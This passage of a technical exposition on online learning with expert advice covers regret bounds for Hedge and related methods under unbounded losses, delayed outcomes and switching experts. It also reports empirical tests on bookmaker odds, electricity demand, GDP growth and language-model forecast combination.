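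Quantile forecasting has the same problem. A grid operator who wants the level that demand will exceed on one day in ten can score experts with the pinball loss, which is 0.9 per unit when demand exceeds the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it falls short. This loss consists of two straight lines, so it is not exp-concave. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) points out that the second-order error in the analysis then remains and leads to the √T rate.

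The small bounds for squared loss assume that the forecaster can announce a number that no expert proposed. If the forecaster must instead copy one expert, drawn at random according to the weights, the expected loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, which includes the variance v. When the experts predict 0 and 1 and a coin flip decides the outcome, the copied forecast has a squared loss of 0 or 1, the same as its absolute loss, so the coin-flip lower bound applies and the regret grows with √T. For such a forecaster, the right rate is √(8 ln k / T), and the expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln k).

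## What does the guarantee require, and what does it leave out?

The square-root bound holds for convex losses in a known, bounded range, and it assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. It compares the forecaster only with the best single expert. Relaxing any of these conditions usually requires a different method and leads to larger regret.

### Losses without a limit

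A forecaster who knows the largest possible loss B only has to divide the learning rate by B. Without that knowledge, one extreme outcome can make any fixed rate fail. Suppose two experts always predict 0 and 1, respectively, and the forecaster uses η = 1/2. A typing error makes the first outcome 100, and every later outcome is 0. In round 1 the experts lose 10,000 and 9,801, so the second expert leads by 199 and has about 10^43 times the weight of the first. The forecaster predicts almost exactly 1 for nearly 200 rounds, until the first expert catches up. Its regret is 98, whereas with outcomes in [0,1] it could not exceed 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4. An error of size Y gives a regret of roughly Y, whatever the fixed η.

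A common remedy is clipping. When a round contains a loss larger than any before, the forecaster scales down all of that round's losses by the same factor before updating the weights, so that the largest equals the previous maximum. If the previous maximum is 1 and the experts now lose 100 and 50, the update uses 1 and 0.5. The scaled losses therefore stay within the range that the learning rate allows for. The forecaster still suffers the real losses. Each new maximum adds at most its increase over the previous one to the regret, and these increases add up to at most the largest loss of all.

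For bounded losses that extra term is small compared with √T, but *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* shows that it can be the largest part of the bound. Suppose every expert loses 100 with probability 1/10,000 in each round and 0 otherwise, so the average squared loss is 1. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the largest loss averages 63, while √(T ln k) is 48. With a thousand experts and losses of 1,000 that are rare enough to keep the average squared loss at 1, the largest loss averages 632, while √(T ln k) is 83. The paper's forecaster clips each expert's losses on that expert's own scale and skips the most extreme updates. If the average squared loss is at most θ, its expected regret is of the order of √(θT ln k), and it doesn't need θ as an input.

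### Tails too heavy for an average square

Some quantities have such extreme values that even the average square may be infinite. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, motivate the problem with asset returns and electricity prices. They assume only that the average of |loss|^(1+ε) is at most θ, for some ε between 0 and 1, and prove that the best possible expected regret is of the order of

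(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln k)^(ε/(1+ε)).

For ε = 1 the bound is √(θT ln k). For ε = 1/2 it grows like T^(2/3), so the regret per round still tends to zero, but more slowly.

Their lower bound uses one expert who never has a loss. Every other expert has a large loss B with a small probability q in each round, and no loss otherwise. A round without losses doesn't help the forecaster tell the experts apart, and after n rounds about k × exp(−qn) of the bad experts still have no losses. The forecaster therefore needs about (ln k)/q rounds to find the good expert. Following a bad expert adds qB to the loss per round on average, so the regret is on the order of B ln k. The opponent makes B as large as the condition on the average allows while keeping (ln k)/q within the T rounds, which gives the formula above.

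A forecaster who knows ε and θ can reach this rate with exponential weights. The learning rate in round t is η(t) = ((1 + ln k)/(θt))^(1/(1+ε)), and the forecaster ignores its regret towards an expert in any round where the absolute value of that regret exceeds 1/η(t). Shibukawa and Ito also give a more complicated method that reaches the same rate without knowing ε or θ. The earlier clipping method doesn't reach it for ε below 1, because it leaves a rare spike out of the weights but still lowers the learning rate in response, which makes its later updates too small.

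### Unbounded logarithmic loss

Boundedness isn't always necessary. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, but it is exp-concave, so a forecaster who averages the probabilities of k experts has a regret of at most ln k. The lack of an upper limit is a problem again if the forecaster averages log odds instead (logarithmic pooling), which gives more influence to confident forecasts. For example, forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5 pool to about 0.03, whereas their plain average is about 0.25.

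Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, study a forecaster who chooses the weights for pooling experts' forecasts before seeing those forecasts, and who competes with the best fixed weights. If the opponent is unrestricted, a single round can cause regret proportional to T, the number of rounds. Suppose two experts have equal weights, the first gives rain a probability of e^(−T), the second gives it 1/2, and it rains. The pooled probability is about e^(−T/2), so the forecaster's log loss is about T/2. The second expert's log loss is only 0.69, and it stays there if that expert forecasts perfectly from then on.

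To rule this out, Neyman and Roughgarden assume that every expert is calibrated, meaning that when an expert says 10%, the event has a 10% chance given that forecast. An event to which an expert gives probability e^(−T) then happens with probability e^(−T). The opponent can still choose how the experts' forecasts relate to one another. Under this assumption, their algorithm has expected regret of order √T × ln T. The result also holds if no expert understates a probability by more than a constant factor. However, the bound grows faster than k^(5/4), where k is the number of experts, and users have to trust the experts' calibration, which the Hedge analysis does not require.

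### Drawing an expert at random

A forecaster who must answer yes or no, and loses 1 for a wrong answer, can't rely on averaging because that loss isn't convex. An opponent can force a regret of at least T/2 on any deterministic rule, just as it can when the forecaster copies the leader.

If the forecaster copies one expert drawn at random according to the weights, its expected regret stays within the square-root bound for any loss in [0,1], convex or not. The opponent may know the probabilities but must choose the outcome before seeing which expert is drawn.

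An unlucky forecaster can do worse than this average. In each round, the actual loss minus the expected loss has mean zero given the past and lies in an interval of width 1. Hoeffding's lemma and Markov's inequality then show that the total of these differences exceeds a with probability at most exp(s²T/8 − sa), for any s > 0. The best choice, s = 4a/T, gives exp(−2a²/T), which equals δ when a = √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

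regret ≤ √((T/2) ln k) + √((T/2) ln(1/δ)).

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, expected regret is at most 33.9. Regret is at most 67.9 with 90% probability and at most 81.9 with 99% probability. Gopalan and Kumar (2015), in *Online Prediction & Learning*, derive the extra term in the high-probability bounds from Hoeffding's inequality for independent variables, which is enough if the outcomes are fixed in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a version of the inequality that allows the opponent to react to earlier draws.

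Regret compares the forecaster with each expert on the outcomes that actually occurred. If the opponent reacts to the forecaster's predictions, those outcomes might have been different had the forecaster followed one expert throughout. A small regret therefore doesn't guarantee that the forecaster did nearly as well as it would have by following the best expert. This hardly matters for weather forecasts, but it can matter for a large stock trader whose trades move prices.

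Hannan's older method randomises without weights. The forecaster adds a random number to each expert's cumulative loss and copies the expert with the smallest total. If the random numbers are uniform between 0 and √(Tk), the expected regret is at most 2√(Tk), or 200 in the example with ten experts. Drawing them from a two-sided exponential distribution instead reduces the dependence on k from √k to √(ln k).

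### Outcomes that arrive late

Many forecasting questions resolve months after the forecast. Suppose the forecaster makes D more forecasts before learning the outcome of a given round. The simplest response is to run Hedge on the outcomes that have arrived. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, prove that for losses in [0,1]

regret ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT/8 + η × (sum of all delays)/4.

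The last term arises because each missing round of losses changes the forecaster's expected loss by at most η/4. With a constant delay of D rounds, the best η gives a regret bound of √((T/2)(1 + 2D) ln k).

Running D + 1 separate forecasters in rotation gives a better bound. Each handles every (D + 1)th question, so its previous outcome has always arrived before it forecasts again. Each forecaster plays T/(D + 1) rounds, and the total regret is at most √((T/2)(1 + D) ln k). Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit this method to Weinberger and Ordentlich and extend it to delays that vary. In that case, the number of forecasters is one more than the largest number of unresolved questions at any time. Korotin and colleagues object that each forecaster learns from only a fraction of the data.

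The table lists the bounds for ten experts and 1,000 questions. The last column is for squared loss, where each copy uses the aggregating algorithm.

| Delay D | One Hedge forecaster | D + 1 copies of Hedge | D + 1 copies, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 147.9 | 107.3 | 11.5 |
| 99 | 478.7 | 339.3 | 115.1 |

Always forecasting 0.5 has a total squared loss of at most 250, so the two Hedge bounds are useless there when the delay is 99. Someone who answers two questions a week, each resolving after six months, has about 52 open questions at a time. Over ten years, their squared-loss bound is 61, or 0.06 per question.

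No method can avoid this multiplication in the worst case. An opponent can repeat the same forecasts and outcome for D + 1 rounds, so the forecaster learns the outcome too late to use it. This turns the problem into one with T/(D + 1) rounds and losses D + 1 times as large. Joulani and colleagues show that when the outcomes come from a stable random process, delay adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it.

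### When a mixture beats every expert

A fixed mixture can do much better than the best single expert. Suppose it rains on 700 of 1,000 days, and one expert always predicts 0 (no rain) while the other always predicts 1 (rain). Their total losses are 700 and 300. A fixed mixture with 70% of the weight on the second expert always predicts 0.7 and loses 210. The exponentially weighted forecaster instead soon predicts almost exactly 1 and loses about 300, because the second expert's lead grows by 0.4 a day on average.

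The forecaster can include a particular mixture of experts as an additional expert. Adding the plain average of ten experts as an eleventh raises the squared-loss bound for averaging from 2 ln 10 = 4.6 to 2 ln 11 = 4.8, but it also guarantees that the forecaster's total loss exceeds the plain average's by at most 4.8.

To compete with every fixed mixture at once, the forecaster can treat each one as an expert and spread the starting weight evenly over all of them. For an exp-concave loss in [0,1], Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the regret against the best fixed mixture is then at most

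(k/η) ln(eηT/k).

The proof follows the one for single experts. L(q) is the cumulative loss of mixture q, and L(T) is the forecaster's cumulative loss after T rounds. The average of exp(η(L(T) − L(q))) over all mixtures q never exceeds 1. The best mixture is a single point and so has zero weight, but nearby mixtures are almost as good. Moving a fraction λ of the way from the best mixture towards any other raises the total loss by at most λT, because the loss is convex. The mixtures reached this way make up at least a fraction λ^k of the whole set. The regret is therefore at most (k/η) ln(1/λ) + λT, and setting λ = k/(ηT) gives the formula.

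For squared loss with η = 1/2, the bound is 26 in the rain example, well below the mixture's gain of 90 over the better expert. With ten experts, the bound is 98 after 1,000 rounds and 190 after 100,000. Competing with mixtures is therefore worthwhile only if a mixture beats the best expert by a wide margin or the forecaster runs for a long time. The forecaster must also average over a continuous set with k − 1 dimensions, which is much slower than updating k weights.

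Running Hedge on a linear approximation of the loss is simpler and also competes with every mixture of the experts. Its regret bound is √(2T ln k). For squared loss, the forecaster computes its weights using 2(p(t) − y(t)) × f(i,t) as expert i's loss. Because squared loss is convex, the forecaster's regret against any mixture is at most its regret under this linear loss, and no mixture beats the best expert under a linear loss. With ten experts, this bound is smaller than the logarithmic one until about 3,200 rounds.

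Delayed feedback also increases the regret bound. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) studies exp-concave losses for decisions with n numerical components, such as the weights of a mixture. Its regret bound is of order n ln T without delay. Delay adds a term of order n ln T times the longest delay or the square root of the sum of all delays, whichever is smaller.

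### When the best expert changes

Suppose it stays dry for 500 days and then rains for 500 days, and again one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. Each expert loses 500. With η = 1/2, the forecaster loses almost nothing in the first half, but it keeps most of its weight on the first expert until the last few days of the second half. Its total loss is 498.5, so its regret is negative, although someone who switched experts once would have lost nothing.

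Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi handle this by treating every sequence of experts with at most m switches as an expert of its own. The logarithm of the number of such sequences is at most

C = (m + 1) ln k + (T − 1) H(m/(T − 1)), where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

The first part of C accounts for the choice of experts and the second for the timing of the switches. Replacing ln k with C gives a regret of at most √((T/2) C) against the best such sequence.

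The list of sequences is far too long to store, but Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm gets the same guarantee with only k weights. After each normal update, the forecaster takes a fraction α = m/(T − 1) of the total weight and divides it equally among all the experts. Each expert then has at least α/k of the total weight, so one that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly. In the example with one change of weather, fixed share with η = 1/2 loses at most 18.6.

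The table gives the bounds for ten experts and 1,000 rounds.

| Switches m | Square-root bound | Squared loss, averaging | Squared loss, aggregating algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.9 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 79.1 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 150.5 | 90.6 | 22.6 |
| 20 | 270.5 | 292.7 | 73.2 |

*Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* gives general regret bounds of order √(Tm ln(kT)) for bounded losses and m ln(kT) for mixable losses. If m grows in proportion to T, both bounds grow at least linearly in T, which agrees with the earlier result that no forecaster can keep up with the best expert of each day.

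Fixed share takes weight from good experts even in rounds where they have zero loss. The variable share variant takes more weight from experts with larger losses and none from an expert with zero loss. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), variable share's regret under squared loss is of the order of m ln k + m ln(L/m), where m now counts the blocks between switches and L is the loss of the best sequence. This bound does not depend on the horizon T, which helps if some sequence of experts is nearly perfect.

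The forecaster must guess m to set α. Korotin and colleagues avoid this by using α = 1/t in round t, and they extend the method to delayed outcomes. Another approach is to start new copies of Hedge at regular intervals, each of which ignores earlier rounds, and combine them with a second forecaster. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, describes a schedule that needs only ten active copies at round 1,000. Such methods can have regret of order √(n ln T) on every stretch of n consecutive rounds.

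The simplest alternative is to discount old losses, as Chernov and Zhdanov do. With a discount of 1% per round, a loss from 100 rounds ago has about 37% of its original influence, so a formerly leading expert's advantage fades without any explicit switching. Their bound limits regret over the recent past but not total regret.

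## How close do real forecasts come to the bound?

When Vovk and Zhdanov combined bookmakers' forecasts of thousands of sports results, the regret never rose above about 1.2, although the square-root bound was more than 160. Studies of electricity demand and economic growth find that the learning rates derived from worst-case theory are often far too low.

### Bookmakers as experts

The football data cover 6,473 matches in five English competitions, from the Premier League down to the Football Conference, over the 2005/06 to 2007/08 seasons. The experts are eight bookmakers, and the possible outcomes are a home win, a draw and an away win. The tennis data cover 10,087 matches from 2004 to 2007, with four bookmakers and two possible outcomes.

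Bookmakers quote odds instead of probabilities. Odds of 2.00 mean that a winning bet of £1 pays £2, so they correspond to a probability of about 1/2. But the inverse odds for all outcomes add up to more than 1, and the excess, called the overround, favours the bookmaker. Vovk and Zhdanov removed it by dividing each inverse by the sum of the inverses. For example, odds of 2.00, 3.40 and 3.80 have inverses of 0.500, 0.294 and 0.263, which add up to 1.057, so the probabilities are 0.473, 0.278 and 0.249. One football bookmaker did clearly worse than the others, and its average overround was high, about 0.13. Vovk and Zhdanov suggest that when the overround is large, the bookmaker has less need for accurate odds and the conversion to probabilities is less precise.

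They scored the forecasts with the summed Brier score and combined them with the aggregating algorithm at η = 1. The table gives the largest regret at any point in the sequence, relative to the bookmaker with the lowest total loss at that point.

| | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 6,473 | 10,087 |
| Bookmakers | 8 | 4 |
| Largest regret | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Aggregating algorithm's bound, ln k | 2.08 | 1.39 |
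| Square-root bound for losses in [0,2] | 164 | 167 |

The square-root bound is 0.025 per match for football and 0.017 for tennis. The largest regret, divided by the number of matches in the whole sequence, was less than 0.0002.

In tennis, the regret with four bookmakers reached 1.20, which is 87% of the ln k bound. The regret of the aggregating algorithm is at most ln k + ln r, where r is the best expert's current share of the weight. One bookmaker must therefore have held at least 83% of the weight at that point. In football, the same calculation gives a share of at least 40%.

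Many matches take place at the same time, so a real forecaster could not update the weights between them. Vovk and Zhdanov repeated the test with the weights held fixed during simultaneous matches, and the graphs of the losses looked exactly the same.

### Other combining rules on the same matches

Vovk and Zhdanov also ran several other rules on both data sets.

| Rule | Largest regret, football | Largest regret, tennis |
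|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm, η = 1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Weighted average, η = 1 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Weighted average, η from its own bound | 1.66 | 2.45 |
| Weighted average with falling η, best setting in hindsight | 1.89 | 1.51 |
| Hedge (expected loss), best η in hindsight | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Copying the leader | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Plain average | 2.54 | 3.79 |
| Bayes' rule for logarithmic loss | 1.06 | 4.65 |

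The weighted average did best at η = 1, four times the highest rate with a proven guarantee for averaging under this score. The rates that minimise the bound in Vovk and Zhdanov's analysis, 3/16 for football and 1/4 for tennis, both gave larger regret than η = 1. But for the aggregating algorithm, the rate recommended by theory was close to the best on the data.

The plain average's regret slightly exceeded the ln k bound on both data sets. Its largest regret in tennis, 3.79, is less than 0.0004 per match over the whole sequence. Using the learning rate tuned for the square-root bound would have given similar results to the plain average. For football that rate is 0.025, and no bookmaker fell as much as 20 behind the combined forecast, so the best bookmaker would have had at most about 1.7 times the weight of the worst.

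This is an easy test for any combining rule, because the bookmakers' forecasts were good and similar to each other. Even copying the leader, which can have a regret proportional to T, did reasonably well. The results for Hedge and the falling rate also overstate how well those rules perform, because Vovk and Zhdanov chose the settings after seeing the outcomes.

### Electricity demand

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) tests exponential weights with squared loss on electricity demand in Slovakia and France. It reports the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average loss. Some experts make no forecast on some days, for example in summer or near public holidays. The forecaster then divides the weight among the others, and the regret against each expert counts only the rounds in which that expert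 made a forecast.

In Slovakia, 35 experts forecast electricity demand between 11:00 and 12:00 on 1,095 days. Median demand was 703 megawatts (MW). The plain average of the forecasts had an RMSE of 31.1 MW, compared with 30.4 MW for the best expert and 29.2 MW for the best fixed mixture. The theoretical learning rate for the exponentially weighted forecaster was about 8 × 10⁻⁸, and the best rate in hindsight was 50 times as high, at 4 × 10⁻⁶. With the best rate, the forecaster's RMSE was 30.5 MW, almost the same as the best expert's.

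Devaine and colleagues also ran the version that computes its weights from a linear approximation of the loss. Its regret bound holds against every fixed mixture. The learning rate that worked best was about 5,000 times the theoretical one. At that rate the RMSE was 28.2, lower than that of the best fixed mixture, which is possible because the weights can change over time.

In France, 24 experts forecast electricity demand for every half hour on 320 days in 2007 and 2008. The forecaster had to issue all 48 forecasts for the next 24 hours at noon, so it could update the weights only once a day. The plain average had an RMSE of 0.724 gigawatts, the best expert 0.782 and the best fixed mixture 0.683. The theoretical rates were of the order of 10⁻⁶.

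| Learning rate | RMSE, usual weights | RMSE, linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| 2 × 10⁻² | 0.784 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 0.784 | 0.629 |

At the theoretical learning rate, both versions match the plain average to three decimals. A much higher rate reduces the linear version's error by 13%, which lowers its average squared loss by about a quarter. But it makes the usual version worse than the plain average, because almost all the weight goes to one expert, and a mixture does better than any single expert on these data.

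Fifteen of the French experts were variants of one model, eight were variants of another, and the last used a different method. Giving each of these three groups a third of the starting weight reduced the usual version's best error from 0.718 to 0.684 but made little difference to the linear version.

The best rates in these comparisons are known only in hindsight, so Devaine and colleagues also tested a forecaster that runs several rates in parallel and always uses the one that has done best so far. With 25 rates between 10⁻⁸ and 1, its errors on the Slovakian data were 30.7 for the usual version and 28.4 for the linear one, against 30.5 and 28.2 for the best fixed rates. This method has no regret guarantee, but it recovered most of the gain.

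### Why worst-case analysis recommends low rates

Koolen, van Erven and Grünwald (2014), in *Learning the Learning Rate for Prediction with Expert Advice*, also report, more generally, that learning rates with theoretical guarantees often lead to more regret in practice than higher rates chosen by trial and error. In the regret bound (ln k)/η + ηT/8, the first term can be realistic, but the second allows for the worst possible losses in every round. Real losses are usually much milder, so minimising the bound gives too low a rate.

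The bound overstates the regret partly because it allows for much larger losses than the experts typically had. Slovakian demand could reach 1,020 MW, so the formula allows for a squared error of about a million, while the experts' typical squared error was about 900. An expert with an RMSE of 40 MW over all 1,095 days would have a total loss about 740,000 higher than the best expert, whose RMSE was 30.4 MW. After those three years, the best expert would have only 1.06 times the weight of the worse one at η = 8 × 10⁻⁸, but 19 times the weight at η = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

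The curvature of squared loss can justify part of the increase. If every expert forecasts every day and no expert's error exceeds D, the weighted average can use a learning rate of up to 1/(2D²). With D = 1,020 MW the limit is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, well below the best rate in Slovakia. A rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is within the limit if errors are known never to exceed 354 MW, which is more than ten times the typical error.

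The bound also assumes that the experts' losses have the largest possible variance, 1/4, in every round. If V is the sum of the actual variances, the second term is closer to ηV/2 for small η, and the best learning rate is about √(2 ln k / V). This equals the usual √(8 ln k / T) when V = T/4. If the variances are 100 times smaller than 1/4, the best rate is ten times higher.

Finally, an opponent can reverse every lead, whereas the better forecaster in real data often stays better. de Rooij and colleagues constructed a sequence of 1,000 rounds in which one of two experts pulls steadily ahead and finishes with a loss of 468, against 532 for the other. There, a higher learning rate never increased the regret. But the worst-case rate also has to protect against the alternating sequence, where a high rate leads to very large regret.

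But a forecaster can't simply multiply the theoretical rate by 50. In Slovakia, the usual version had an RMSE of 32.7 at η = 10⁻⁴, worse than the plain average. Koolen and colleagues propose a method that learns the rate from a grid that includes values far above those with earlier guarantees. Its regret is at most the regret at the best rate in hindsight times a modest factor, which grows like a power of the logarithm of k and of 1/η. De Rooij and colleagues had asked whether a method could come within a constant factor of every fixed rate, and they suspected that such a method might not exist.

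### A thousand forecasts of economic growth

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, tested the rules with many experts and few rounds. They forecast quarterly US gross domestic product (GDP) growth over 48 quarters, using 33 monthly and daily economic and financial series. The experts in each ensemble were 1,000 echo state networks, which are neural networks whose random internal connections stay fixed, so only the output layer needs training.

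With a thousand experts, the square-root bound is useful only for 56 or more rounds, so we would have to test whether Hedge works on 48 quarters of data.

Ballarin and colleagues tested 16 ensembles, combining four network designs with four ways of varying the networks within an ensemble. The table summarises the ratio of each ensemble's mean squared error to the error of always predicting the average growth in the training data. A simple model that predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth had a ratio of 0.758.

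| Rule | Average over 16 ensembles | Range | Ensembles where it beat the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.81 | 0.73–0.92 | |
| Hedge, fixed rate | 0.68 | 0.59–0.84 | 16 |
| Hedge, falling rate | 0.67 | 0.56–0.85 | 16 |
| AdaHedge | 0.58 | 0.48–0.71 | 16 |
| Copying the leader | 0.63 | 0.47–0.91 | 14 |

AdaHedge, which sets its learning rate from past errors, did best in eight of the 16 ensembles, and copying the leader did best in the other eight. But copying the leader was worse than the plain average in two ensembles, and much worse in one of them (0.907 against 0.741).

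Some of the experts were poor, which raised the plain average's error. In the two most varied types of ensemble, a fifth of the networks had a setting that pushed their forecasts close to zero. For one network design, varying the settings raised the plain average's error from 0.730 to 0.832 and lowered the error of copying the leader from 0.587 to 0.465. A diverse pool helps if the rule can identify the good experts quickly.

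These results are less conclusive than 16 comparisons might suggest, because all 16 ensembles forecast the same 48 quarters, and a few unusual quarters could have decided many of the comparisons. Squared errors for GDP growth also have no natural upper limit, but when Ballarin and colleagues repeated the test with weights based on losses clipped and rescaled to [0,1], the results for AdaHedge and copying the leader changed little.

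Equal starting weights can add substantial error when the first outcomes arrive late. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives an example with exchange-rate data, in which Hedge combines a fixed forecasting model with one that keeps adjusting to new data. The adjusting model kept half the weight until the first losses arrived, after 96 forecasts, although using that model alone raised the error by 65%. Running the same Hedge updates beforehand on earlier, held-out data reduced that model's starting weight to almost zero, and the combination then matched the fixed model from the first forecast.

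### Combining language models

Economists call the strong record of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle. Elliott and Liao, cited by Ballarin and colleagues, find that even the ideal weights may improve little on equal ones when forecast errors are correlated in the ways usually seen in practice. Estimating the weights from data adds further error.

Plain averaging is also a strong baseline for language models. In the *AIA Forecaster* tests, the mean of ten forecasts from the same system had a Brier score of 0.1140 on 1,610 questions, substantially better than a single forecast drawn at random. Because the forecasts come from one system, none is reliably better than the others, and there is little to gain from learning weights. An additional AI agent that investigated disagreements between the forecasts improved on the mean.

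Learning weights can help more when the models differ. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models, combined using weights learned on separate training questions, could match the strongest model in their group. It used ForecastBench data on 70 language-model forecasters, divided into 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one weaker pair outperformed the strongest model. There were about 70 pairs per group, so some of these successes may be luck. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

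*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) measured regret against the best fixed weighting in an online experiment with language-model agents and found 7.4 after 100 rounds, 36.4 after 500 and 80.8 after 1,000. These numbers do not support a √T bound, although the paper presents them as confirmation of one. Regret rose by a factor of 10.9 between 100 and 1,000 rounds, while √T growth would have raised it by a factor of about 3.2. The average regret per round stayed between 0.073 and 0.081, but with √T growth it would have fallen to about 0.023.

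A regret bound against the best single expert may be the wrong benchmark if a mixture is much better than any expert. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined four language models with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, on 4,974 yes/no questions. The weights were fitted by regression on questions that had already resolved, and could be negative. After calibration, the best language model had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecast, but the combination improved on that forecast by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

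The calibrated forecast's Brier score was 0.0757, an improvement that lowers the total loss over all the questions by about 12.6. With these five sources as experts, the weighted average at η = 1/2 is guaranteed a total loss at most 3.2 above that of the best source, but this doesn't guarantee any of the gain from calibration. The bound for competing with every fixed mixture is about 72, far more than the gain, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

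The language models helped more on questions where fewer people had traded or forecast. They also helped more when they forecast independently. The possible gain from combining their forecast with the existing one fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 per question, when Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first.
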